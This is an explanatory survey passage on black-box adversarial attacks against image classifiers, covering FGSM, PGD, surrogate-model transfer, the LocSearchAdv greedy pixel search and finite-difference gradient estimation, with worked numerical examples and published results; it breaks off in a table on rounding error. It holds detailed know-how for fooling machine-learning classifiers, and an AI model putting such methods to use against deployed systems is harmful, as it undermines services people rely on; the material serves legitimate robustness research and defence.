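# Greedy local search and gradient approximation in black-box adversarial attacks

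## What the attacker wants and what the exact gradient gives

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. The attacker changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

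The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. The gradient shows which way to change every pixel at once. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the model and read its outputs, and so must get this information by experiment. One way is greedy local search, in which the attacker tries small changes, keeps the ones that help most, and repeats. Another is gradient approximation, in which the attacker measures how the output responds to small changes and uses the measurements to estimate the gradient. The natural standard for judging both methods is the attack that would be possible with the exact gradient.

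### Goals and budgets

Christian Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem formally in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong class, and looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier choose that class while keeping every pixel in range. This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the answer with a general-purpose optimiser.

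Much of the later work turns the question around. It fixes the permitted size of the change in advance, as a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ (epsilon), and asks how much damage fits inside it. "Size" needs a definition, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three in common use:

- The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many inputs changed, however large each change is. (For colour images they count pixels.)
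- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input. A budget of 0.01 allows the attacker to move every pixel value by up to 0.01, all at the same time.

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives a change with an $\ell_\infty$ size of only 0.01 but an $\ell_2$ size of about 5.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm is a perfect measure of what people notice, so a budget is a convention for similarity and doesn't guarantee that two images will look similar to people.

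An untargeted attack succeeds if the model picks any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if the model picks one particular wrong class.

### What each attacker sees

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. One input together with the output it returns is a query, and a black-box attacker's effort is measured in queries. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) note in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker who sends too many queries to a paid service may reach a quota or get caught.

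Black-box attackers differ in how much they learn from each query. In a score-based attack they see the model's probabilities or other confidence scores, while in a label-only attack they see only the predicted class. Papernot and colleagues assumed label-only access. They argued that real attackers have access to labels more often than to probabilities, though they acknowledged that labels carry less information about the model.

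Even attacks in the same paper can assume access to different model outputs. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes one attack that alters randomly selected pixels and needs only the label. Its stronger attack, a greedy local search, also needs the probability of the true class. It helps to check what each query returned before comparing query counts between methods.

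### The attack as an optimisation problem

Both kinds of attacker need a number to push on. That number is the loss $L(x, y)$, which measures how wrong the model's output on input $x$ is for the true class $y$. A usual choice is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. It is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as that probability falls. An untargeted attack then amounts to a constrained maximisation over the change $\delta$:

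$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

For a neural network no formula gives the best $\delta$, because the loss bends in complicated ways as the input moves. Close to $x$, however, a straight-line approximation works:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y).$$

Here $g$ is the input gradient, the vector of the loss's rates of change with respect to each input value. (Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the model's parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input.)

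With the loss in this form, the best change is easy to find. The product $g \cdot \delta$ is a sum with one term, $g_i \delta_i$, for each input, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately. So the attacker can maximise each term on its own: move input $i$ up by $\epsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and down by $\epsilon$ if it is negative. The whole step is

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

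This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses only the signs of the derivatives, which matters a good deal for attackers who have to estimate the derivatives. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step is $\epsilon g / \|g\|_2$, along the gradient itself, so the magnitudes matter too. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class instead of the true one and steps against the gradient (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

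Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small step has such a large effect. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the signed step changes its output by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the step stays at $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because changes in the right and wrong directions cancel on average.

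A single step was often enough to fool the networks of 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. That budget would be very large for a photograph. They argue that it is acceptable for MNIST because nearly all of its pixels are either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits.

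FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point, and by the end of a full-sized step the slope may be quite different. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the input to the permitted region. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

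*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured how much repeating the gradient step strengthens an attack. The target was a network trained to resist attacks while classifying images from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, reduced accuracy to 56.1%. With the same budget, PGD reduced it to 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty.

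They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of the individual images they tested, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is reasonable for networks like theirs, but for some models the exact gradient is a poor guide.

### What a gradient costs

A white-box attacker can get the exact gradient with little computation. The model and its loss form a long chain of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials. The forward pass runs this chain from input to loss. Backpropagation then works backward from the loss, computing how fast the loss changes with each intermediate value and reusing the rates it has already found further along the chain. By the time it reaches the inputs, it has computed all $d$ derivatives.

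*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) bounds the work needed to compute the gradient. The reverse sweep handles each link between two values exactly once, with a fixed amount of work per link. The number of links is at most a constant multiple of the number of operations in the forward pass. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes at most a constant times the work of evaluating the function once, and the constant does not depend on the number of inputs.

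*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) often puts it at about 4 to 5. The difference hardly matters for the comparison with black-box methods. The main drawback is memory use, since the reverse sweep needs the intermediate values from the forward pass.

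None of this helps an attacker who cannot see the operations. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that without the program, there is no chain of operations to run backwards. The attacker is left with finite differences, which means changing one input by a small amount $h$ and dividing the resulting change in output by $h$.

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i,\, y) - L(x,\, y)}{h}$$

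Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The approximation error depends on $h$. The estimate takes one query at the original input, which serves as the baseline for every coordinate, and one more query per coordinate, for a total of $d + 1$.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) work this out for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier at the time, which takes the 268,203-value images described above. One gradient estimate would need 268,204 queries, so twenty steps of PGD would need about 5.4 million queries for a single image. The white-box attacker would run twenty forward and twenty backward passes.

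### An example with four inputs

A very small classifier shows all of this in numbers. It has two classes and four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and it gives the true class the probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

$$z = 2a - b + 0.5c + 0d + 0.25.$$

When all four inputs are 0.5, $z = 1$ and $p = 0.731$, so the classifier is correct with some margin. It becomes wrong when $z$ drops below 0, which puts $p$ below 0.5.

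Backpropagation starts from the output. The rate of change of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.197. The sweep computes that number once and multiplies it by each input's weight, which gives the gradient of the probability as $(0.393, -0.197, 0.098, 0)$. The attacker wants $p$ to fall, so the signed step goes against this gradient. (The loss rises as $p$ falls, so its gradient has the opposite signs, and this is the same step that FGSM takes along the gradient of the loss.)

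With a budget of 0.3, $a$ and $c$ go down to 0.2, $b$ goes up to 0.8, and $d$ does not change because its derivative is zero. Now $z = -0.05$ and $p = 0.488$, so the decision flips.

The straight-line approximation of $p$ would have predicted 0.525, just short of a flip. The real drop was larger because the sigmoid curve gets steeper from $z = 1$ to $z = 0$. The direction was still the best one, because $z$ is linear in the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the type of model used here, and that no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget does more damage. Of the eight ways to move $a$, $b$ and $c$ up or down by 0.3, only this one flips the decision, so a random guess would probably have failed.

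A score-based attacker can get to the same place with five queries. Raising $a$ by 0.1 lifts the probability from 0.73106 to 0.76852, so the finite difference is 0.375 where the exact derivative is 0.393. The other inputs go the same way:

| Input | Exact derivative | Finite difference, $h = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.393 | 0.375 |
| $b$ | −0.197 | −0.201 |
| $c$ | 0.098 | 0.097 |
| $d$ | 0 | 0 |

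The estimates of the nonzero gradient components are all slightly off, but every sign is correct. The $\ell_\infty$ step uses only the signs, so the attacker with five queries makes exactly the same move as an attacker who has the model. A label-only attacker who sends the same five inputs learns almost nothing, because the classifier returns the true class all five times.

### Surrogate models

Before attackers began to estimate gradients by querying the target, Papernot and colleagues had found a way to use exact gradients from a different model. The attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the target, then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate. The method depends on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example for one model often fools another model trained for the same task.

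The target was a digit classifier trained and hosted by MetaMind, an online service. It returned only labels. In one version of the experiment, the attackers drew 100 digits by hand, labelled them by querying the target, and trained a surrogate on the result. They then made a copy of each input, shifted it slightly in a direction to which the surrogate's output was sensitive, and queried the target for the copies' labels. Each round doubled the collection, and six rounds brought it to 6,400 labelled inputs.

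The finished surrogate classified only 67% of real test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples that FGSM produced from it at a budget of 0.3. The misclassification rate was 84.24% when the surrogate's training started from 150 MNIST test images instead of the researchers' own drawings.

The attacker queries the target only while building the surrogate and can then attack any number of images without further queries, whereas finite differences require new queries for every image. The attack is weaker, however, because the exact gradient is the surrogate's rather than the target's. On the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of PGD with the network's own gradients cut accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. With gradients from an independently trained copy, accuracy fell only to 64.2%, and with gradients from a version trained without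 attacks, only to 86.0%.

An attacker who is unsure how closely the surrogate resembles the target therefore has a reason to query the target directly about each image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did this later in 2016, without a surrogate.

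## Greedy local search over pixels, 2016–2017

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan first asked whether an attacker who knows nothing about a network can fool it by changing just one pixel. On small images this often worked if the change was large enough. They then built a more careful attack that changes a few pixels at a time and chooses them by querying the network.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe this second attack as computing an "implicit approximation" to the gradient. If that is right, an attacker can recover part of the gradient without backpropagation by observing only the probability of the true class. Their 2016 preprint and their shorter 2017 workshop paper, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, both make this claim and use the same algorithm. Only the preprint contains the single-pixel experiments and a test of the gradient claim, and only the workshop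 paper contains targeted attacks.

### Critical pixels

Both papers work with normalised images. Normalisation shifts and rescales the pixel values before the network receives them, so that the valid range runs from a negative lower bound to a positive upper bound. The basic operation takes one pixel $i$ and replaces its value in each colour channel $b$ with a strength $p$ times the sign of that value:

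$$x_{i,b} \;\rightarrow\; p \cdot \mathrm{sign}(x_{i,b}).$$

With $p = 1$, a pixel value of 0.3 becomes 1 and a value of −0.3 becomes −1. The value keeps its sign, and the other pixels don't change. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if this operation alone makes the network misclassify the image.

To find out how common critical pixels are, they drew 1,000 random test images from each of four datasets and kept those that the network classified correctly. On each image they tried randomly chosen pixels one at a time, using one query per trial. They made half as many trials as the image has pixels, so a 32-by-32 CIFAR10 image got 512. They ran the test with strengths of 1, 5, 10 and 100.

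Even a strength of 1 was sometimes enough to change the classification. In one example, altering a single pixel made the network classify an automobile as a truck, and in another, a cat as a dog. At a strength of 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR10 images were critical. Critical pixels were less common in MNIST digits and in STL10, a set of 96-by-96 photographs. Their explanation is that most of an MNIST image is background and that a single pixel matters less in a larger image.

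For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they instead changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224-by-224 image. With up to 5,000 trials per image, the pattern was the same, and stronger changes made successful sets easier to find.

They acknowledge that a large $p$ can push a pixel outside the valid range, so an attacker who can only upload ordinary image files could not use such a change. The experiment therefore shows that these networks could be extremely sensitive to one out-of-range input value, but it doesn't yet amount to a practical attack. The greedy search avoids this problem by making smaller, valid changes to several more carefully chosen pixels.

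### LocSearchAdv step by step

Local search is an old method for problems such as scheduling and logistics, where trying every combination would take too long. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's version, LocSearchAdv, tries changes to one pixel at a time to reduce the network's probability for the true class.

1. Choose the pixels to test. In the first round, these are a random 10% of the image.
2. Probe each of them. The attacker makes a copy of the current image, applies the operation above to one pixel with strength $p$, sends the copy to the network, and notes the probability of the true class. This takes one query per pixel.
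3. Rank the probes by that probability and pick the $t$ pixels whose probes lowered it most.
4. Change those $t$ pixels in the current image, all at once, by multiplying their values by a factor $r$. If a result falls outside the valid range, wrap it round to the other end.
5. Query the new image. If the network misclassifies it, stop.
6. Otherwise, draw a square around each pixel just changed, reaching $d$ pixels in every direction. The pixels in these squares are the ones to test in the next round.

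The experiments used $t = 5$, $d = 5$ and $r = 3/2$, and limited the search to 150 rounds, so it could change at most 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, the search excluded it for the next 30 rounds to avoid repeatedly altering the most sensitive pixels.

The search uses the probe strength $p$ only to find out which pixels matter, and $p$ has no upper limit. It raises $p$ if the probability of the true class stays close to 1 after the probes, and lowers $p$ if that probability becomes low, for example below 0.3. The factor $r$ determines the change that stays in the image, and the wrapping in step 4 guarantees that the final image is valid. Some of the probes may not be valid, so an attacker whose target accepts only valid images still faces part of the earlier difficulty.

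Unusually, the algorithm wraps out-of-range pixel values around to the other end of the range instead of clipping them. If the valid range is −1 to 1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.75, which is within the range. A value of 0.8 would become 1.2, so the algorithm subtracts the width of the range, 2, and gets −0.8, whereas clipping would give 1. A bright pixel can therefore turn dark in one step, even though the probe only tested making it brighter.

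Step 3 of the printed pseudocode also contains a mistake. Both versions sort the probes in descending order of the true class's probability and take the first $t$, which selects the pixels that lowered that probability least, although the accompanying text describes the pixels that cause a larger drop as the useful ones. For targeted attacks, the workshop version sorts in increasing order of the target class's probability, which is also backwards. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, because a search that kept the least useful pixels would hardly have produced the results below. The Royal Bank of Canada's *advertorch / attacks / localsearch.py*, which implements the attack in the later AdverTorch library, puts the lowest probability first instead.

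### One round on four inputs

The four-input classifier from the previous section shows what information the probes provide and how the search uses it. All four inputs start at 0.5, where the probability of the true class is 0.731. The valid range is −1 to 1, with $p = 1$ and $t = 1$. The search probes every input, since 10% of four is less than one. Each probe moves one input from 0.5 to 1.

| Input | Exact derivative of the probability | Probability after the probe | Finite difference from the probe |
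|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.393 | 0.881 | 0.299 |
| $b$ | −0.197 | 0.622 | −0.217 |
| $c$ | 0.098 | 0.777 | 0.092 |
| $d$ | 0 | 0.731 | 0 |

The lowest probability is 0.622, so the search selects $b$. It multiplies $b$ by 1.5, which gives 0.75, and the probability falls to 0.679. The classifier is still correct, so the search continues for another round.

Input $a$ has twice the gradient of $b$, and lowering $a$ would have done far more damage. But the probe can only raise a positive input, and raising $a$ helps the classifier, so the search ranks $a$ last. If $a$ had started at −0.5, the probe would have lowered it to −1 and the search would have chosen it immediately.

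The last column of the table shows that the finite differences have the correct signs even with moves of 0.5, so an attacker who used them as gradient estimates could still take the FGSM step. LocSearchAdv uses the probes only to rank the pixels, then picks the top one and discards the rest of the information, including the very large rise for $a$ that shows where the classifier is weakest.

Input $b$ is now off limits for 30 rounds. In the second round, the search changes $d$, because that probe has no effect and so gives the lowest probability of the remaining probes. Only $a$ and $c$ remain in the third round, and both probes raise the probability. The algorithm has no rule for rejecting a harmful change, so it changes $c$, and the probability rises to 0.706.

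The wrapping can also make the attack worse. If $b$ had started at 0.8 and the others at 0.5, the probability would have been 0.668, and the probe on $b$ would again have given the lowest result, 0.622. The update would then have changed $b$ to −0.8 and raised the probability to 0.909.

A classifier with four inputs exaggerates these problems, because a photograph has thousands of pixels and an attacker can do without the best one if pushing many others outward helps. Still, the example shows how the search can miss the most influential input even after probing it directly.

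### In what sense this approximates the gradient

Write $f(x)$ for the probability of the true class. The straight-line approximation from the previous section gives the effect of a probe on pixel $i$:

$$f(\text{probe on } i) - f(x) \;\approx\; \sum_b \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,b}}\,\big(p \cdot \mathrm{sign}(x_{i,b}) - x_{i,b}\big).$$

The claim holds to the extent that the ranking depends on the derivatives. But the bracket multiplies each derivative by how far the probe moves the pixel's value, which differs between pixels. With $p = 1$, a value of 0.1 moves by 0.9 and a value of 0.9 moves by only 0.1. A pixel with a modest derivative whose value moves far can therefore rank above a more sensitive pixel whose value is already near 1. An ordinary finite difference avoids this by dividing by the size of the move.

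The sum over $b$ also merges the three colour channels into one number, so the attacker never learns the separate derivatives for red, green and blue. The moves are also large, so the linear approximation can be inaccurate. For input $a$ above, the formula predicts a probability of 0.928 after the probe, but the true value is 0.881. With a $p$ of 10 or more, the approximation may be useless. The probe then measures the effect of a large change on the output instead of estimating a derivative, though this is arguably closer to what an attacker wants to know.

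The search is said to approximate the gradient only implicitly, because it ranks the pixels it has probed, based on a large move in one direction for each, and never computes a gradient vector. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper on label-only methods, accepts this claim and classes the search among attacks that estimate the gradient numerically, as a black-box variant of JSMA. JSMA is a white-box attack by Papernot and colleagues that uses exact derivatives to find the most sensitive inputs and changes only those.

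In the preprint, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan checked the claim against exact gradients. They computed a saliency map for ImageNet pictures, which scores each pixel by the largest absolute derivative of the true class's probability among its colour channels:

$$M_i = \max_b \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,b}}\right|.$$

They then checked where the search's chosen pixels fell on this map. On average, the top 10% of pixels by saliency contained just over 23% of the pixels the search had changed, compared with about 10% for a random selection. For a typical image with 200 changed pixels, this means about 46 in the top tenth instead of 20. They calculate that this gap is about 6.1 standard deviations, far too large to be luck.

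That calculation assumes that the 200 pixels are independent draws, but after the first round the search only looks within five pixels of its previous choices, so the chosen pixels cluster. Salient pixels tend to cluster too, so one lucky cluster could account for many hits, and the 6.1 overstates the evidence from a single image. The average over many images is more convincing, and the overlap is probably real.

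The overlap between the changed pixels and the most salient ones is also modest, with about 77% of the changed pixels lying outside the top tenth by saliency. The algorithm accounts for some of the reasons. The search starts with a random 10% of the picture, so its first round usually includes only about a tenth of the most salient pixels. It ignores any pixel for which the outward direction is the wrong one, whereas the saliency map takes absolute values and so counts both directions. Finally, the map describes the original image, while the search ranks pixels on an image already altered in earlier rounds.

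The workshop paper dropped this test but made a stronger claim about the method. The preprint calls the approach "gradient-free", but a year later Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan wrote that they rely on numerical approximations of the gradient, although the algorithm had not changed. A 23% overlap supports a weaker claim, that the search finds influential pixels more often than chance would.

### The comparison with FGSM

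An attack can work well without closely resembling the gradient, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had impressive results. They compared LocSearchAdv with FGSM, which takes one step along the signs of the exact gradient, on 18 networks. Most of the networks used Network-in-Network or VGG, two common architectures at the time. They trained some with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, and some without.

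They gave FGSM a budget of 0.2 in normalised units, the smallest value at which it became competitive, and a budget of 1 on ImageNet, where the pixel values were on a different scale. They also tried the gradient for every possible label and kept the best result. The table gives the percentage of test images the network got wrong, for some of the 18.

| Dataset and network | No attack | LocSearchAdv | FGSM |
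|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Network-in-Network, batch normalisation | 11.65 | 97.63 | 70.69 |
| CIFAR10, VGG, batch normalisation | 11.62 | 97.51 | 11.62 |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network, batch normalisation | 0.33 | 91.42 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR10, Network-in-Network, no batch normalisation | 16.54 | 97.89 | 93.67 |
| STL10, Network-in-Network, no batch normalisation | 35.47 | 52.65 | 87.16 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27 | 93.59 | 85.51 |
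| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40 | 72.07 | 85.05 |

The black-box attack came out ahead on 15 of the 18 networks. It lost on both STL10 networks without batch normalisation and on VGG-19.

These percentages include images that the network misclassified before the attack, which makes some of the gaps look smaller than they are. Among images that were initially classified correctly, LocSearchAdv fooled the CIFAR10 network in the first row on about 97%, and FGSM fooled it on about 67%. On VGG-19 the figures are 48% for LocSearchAdv and 72% for FGSM, and on the STL10 network in the table they are 27% and 80%.

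The losses are on larger images, where the limit of 750 pixels is tighter. The search can change up to 73% of the pixels in a CIFAR10 image, but only 8% in an STL10 image and 1.5% in an ImageNet one. The limit can't fully explain the losses, though, since the search won on the other three ImageNet networks under the same limit.

When the search succeeded, it usually stopped well short of 750 pixels. Its successful attacks changed, on average, around 0.4% to 0.55% of the pixels in ImageNet images and around 3% to 4% in CIFAR10 images, while FGSM changes every pixel. But FGSM was faster. On the first CIFAR10 network it took 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 0.68 for the search, and on VGG-19 it took 24 seconds, compared with 74. The networks were also generally more confident in the wrong answers that FGSM produced.

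Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan add that the search uses less noise. This is correct by their measure, the average absolute change per input value, which is 0.04 on the first CIFAR10 network against 0.20 for FGSM. But the search changes only 3.75% of the pixels, so the values it changes move by roughly 1.1 each, more than five times as far as under FGSM. In the $\ell_2$ norm the two attacks are about equal. On VGG CNN-S, FGSM moves every value by 1, while the search moves a few by something like 67, and its $\ell_2$ size is more than four times as large. (These are estimates from the published averages.) The search makes a much smaller change in the $\ell_0$ norm and a much larger one in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and neither attack is designed to minimize the norm in which the other does better.

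### Why FGSM was a weak opponent

FGSM uses the exact gradient only once, and attacks that use it repeatedly are much stronger, so these results don't show that a black-box attack can beat the exact gradient. In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) tested several attacks on networks compressed for use in cars and small devices, along with the uncompressed originals. FGSM at a strength of 2 reduced the accuracy of one of these networks, the standard ImageNet classifier ResNet18, from 69% to 12.8%. Five steps of PGD at a strength of only 0.5 reduced it to 0.01%.

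In the 2016 table, FGSM produced no adversarial images on any of the four VGG networks with batch normalisation. LocSearchAdv fooled the CIFAR10 network among them on nearly every picture, so adversarial images did exist for it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that batch normalisation makes networks somewhat more resilient because it has a regularising effect, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

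Batch normalisation seems unlikely to be enough of an explanation, since the ResNets that Vemparala and colleagues attacked also have it and one step was enough to damage them. Zero successes over a whole test set suggests instead that the gradient carried no useful information, because of either gradient masking or a fault in the set-up. In either case, the most lopsided rows of the comparison reflect FGSM's failure more than the quality of the search.

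JSMA would have been a fairer comparison. It also changes few pixels but picks them with exact derivatives, so the main difference between the two attacks would have been the quality of their gradient information. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan discuss JSMA among earlier work but did not run it. They chose FGSM because it is efficient and Papernot and colleagues had used it in their surrogate attack. Their experiments therefore don't show how much worse the search performs because it has to guess which pixels matter.

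Vemparala and colleagues also ran the local search itself on ResNets trained on CIFAR10, and got weaker results than the 2016 experiments, which had reduced accuracy on the same dataset to 2% to 3%. They counted a network as broken when its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. With its amplitude fixed at 16, the search broke none of the networks, even after 200 rounds, while PGD broke the uncompressed ones within five to ten steps. The fixed amplitude may explain some of the difference from the 2016 results, because the original search adapts its probe strength to each image. The newer networks may also explain some of it.

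Later tests may also have used somewhat different algorithms under the same name. *Score-based attacks*, a documentation page for the Foolbox attack library, lists the original settings for $r$, $d$, $t$ and the number of rounds, with a default $p$ of 10. The Royal Bank of Canada's code defaults to a $p$ of 1 and only 10 rounds, and it has no 30-round exclusion. Unless the user asks for compatibility with Foolbox, it also starts every round from a fresh copy of the original image, so the changes never build up. A poor result from this version is weak evidence that the published attack performs poorly.

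### Harder goals and retrained networks

Many image classifiers of the time were judged on whether the correct class appeared among their top few predictions, so Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried to push the true class out of the top $k$. They changed only the algorithm's stopping rule. On a CIFAR10 network, the search pushed the true class out of first place for 97.9% of images, out of the top two for 80.8%, out of the top three for 70.2% and out of the top four for 60.0%. The share of pixels changed rose from 3.2% to 7.3%, and the time per image roughly tripled.

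In a targeted attack, the search tries to raise the probability of one chosen class and ranks its probes by how well they do so. In the workshop paper, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used each of the ten CIFAR10 classes as the target in turn. They could get 71.6% of the other images classified as "bird" and 70.8% as "airplane", but only 20.9% as "frog". The average over the ten classes was about 40%, far below the untargeted success rate on the same kind of network. The missing half of the gradient may matter more for targeted attacks. There are usually many ways to lower the true class's probability, which is all an untargeted attack needs, but fewer pixels help to raise one particular class, and the search can use only those that work in the outward direction.

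They also tested attacks by someone who can query only a similar network, not the target. They trained several variants of their CIFAR10 network with different learning rates, filter sizes and numbers of layers. Between 25% and 43% of the adversarial images made for the original also fooled the variants. An attacker with no access to the target could therefore have some success, but querying the target directly works far better.

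Adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training data with their correct labels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that networks trained this way were only 1% to 2% better on average at resisting new local-search attacks. They argue that this is because images with a few wildly altered pixels look nothing like the rest of the data. They give no further detail about these experiments. The finding concerns their own attack, so it doesn't contradict the success Mądry and colleagues had the following year in training networks against PGD.

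### How many queries the search needs

Both papers describe the number of queries as small, but neither reports a count. In the workshop version, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan write that the number of pixels changed also limits the average number of queries. On VGG CNN-S, a successful attack changed 0.43% of 50,176 pixels, or about 216. If the bound were right, the attack would average at most about 216 queries, which is very few.

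The supposed query limit can't be right, because the search has to query every pixel it considers and changes only the best five. In the first round it probes 10% of the image. For a 224-by-224 picture, that takes about 5,000 queries before any pixel is changed, more than 20 times the supposed limit.

The preprint gives a more sensible bound for the later rounds, $2d \times 2d \times t$, or 500 queries with the published settings. The strict maximum is 605, because a square that reaches five pixels in each direction is 11 pixels wide. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan point out that the real number is lower because the squares overlap. Each round also ends with one query to check whether the attack has succeeded, which makes little difference to the total.

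At five pixels a round, changing 216 pixels takes about 43 rounds. A typical successful attack on VGG CNN-S therefore takes roughly 5,000 to 26,000 queries, depending on how much the squares overlap. A search that runs for all 150 rounds could use up to about 80,000. One full finite-difference estimate of the gradient for the same image would take 150,529 queries, about six times the upper estimate for a typical successful attack.

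On small images the saving in queries may disappear. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a full estimate takes 3,073 queries. A typical successful search on the first network in the table changed about 38 pixels, which takes around eight rounds and up to 3,600 queries. The actual number should be a good deal lower, because five large squares are almost certain to overlap in an image with only 1,024 pixels. Even so, an attacker could estimate all the derivatives with a similar number of queries and get a direction for every pixel.

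The AdverTorch code from the Royal Bank of Canada tests at most 128 randomly selected pixels per round, whatever the size of the image. This greatly reduces the number of probes per round but gives the search fewer pixels to choose from. On a large photograph, the first round would cover only about 0.3% of the picture.

The queries are also conspicuous, because few ordinary users would send anything like them. In the first round on an ImageNet photograph, the network receives about 5,000 copies of one picture, each with a different pixel altered. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found adversarial training to be of little use and suggested that defenders might do better to analyse incoming queries and stop the attack while it is still searching.

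## Estimating the gradient by finite differences, from 2017

The greedy local search measures how the output responds to each pixel it probes, but uses the measurements only to rank the pixels. Starting in 2017, several groups used such measurements to estimate the gradient itself, with a value for every input coordinate. They then ran an ordinary white-box attack with the estimate in place of the exact gradient.

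Estimating the gradient makes the comparison with a white-box attacker much cleaner, because both attackers can run the same attack and differ only in the quality of the gradient. That quality depends on how accurately the black-box attacker can measure the slope in one direction and on how many directions it can measure within its query budget.

### The error in one derivative

The finite difference introduced earlier is one-sided, because it only raises the input. Many attacks use the central difference instead, which moves the input both ways:

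$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

This costs two queries per input, but it removes most of the error that comes from curvature. A Taylor expansion shows why. Writing $L'$, $L''$ and $L'''$ for the first three derivatives with respect to input $i$,

$$L(x \pm h e_i) \approx L \pm hL' + \tfrac{h^2}{2}L'' \pm \tfrac{h^3}{6}L'''.$$

The one-sided difference has an error of about $hL''/2$. In the central difference the $L''$ terms cancel, leaving an error of about $h^2L'''/6$. For input $a$ of the four-input classifier, the exact derivative is 0.3932. With $h = 0.1$, the one-sided difference gives 0.375 and the central difference gives 0.3928.

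A smaller $h$ reduces the curvature error but amplifies the effect of errors in the scores. Suppose each score can be wrong by up to $\eta$, because the service rounds it or the computer stores a limited number of digits. The difference between two scores can then be wrong by up to $2\eta$, and dividing by $2h$ gives an error of up to $\eta/h$ in the derivative. If a service rounds its scores to four decimals, $\eta$ is 0.00005, and $h = 0.01$ gives an error of up to 0.005.

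That is an error of about 1% for input $a$. The derivatives for single pixels of a photograph tend to be far smaller. If a derivative is 0.001, the true scores of the two probes differ by only 0.00002, so the rounded scores will usually be identical and the attacker will estimate a slope of zero.

The table shows both errors for input $a$ when the probability comes back with four decimals.

| $h$ | Curvature error | Largest rounding error |
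|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | negligible | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |
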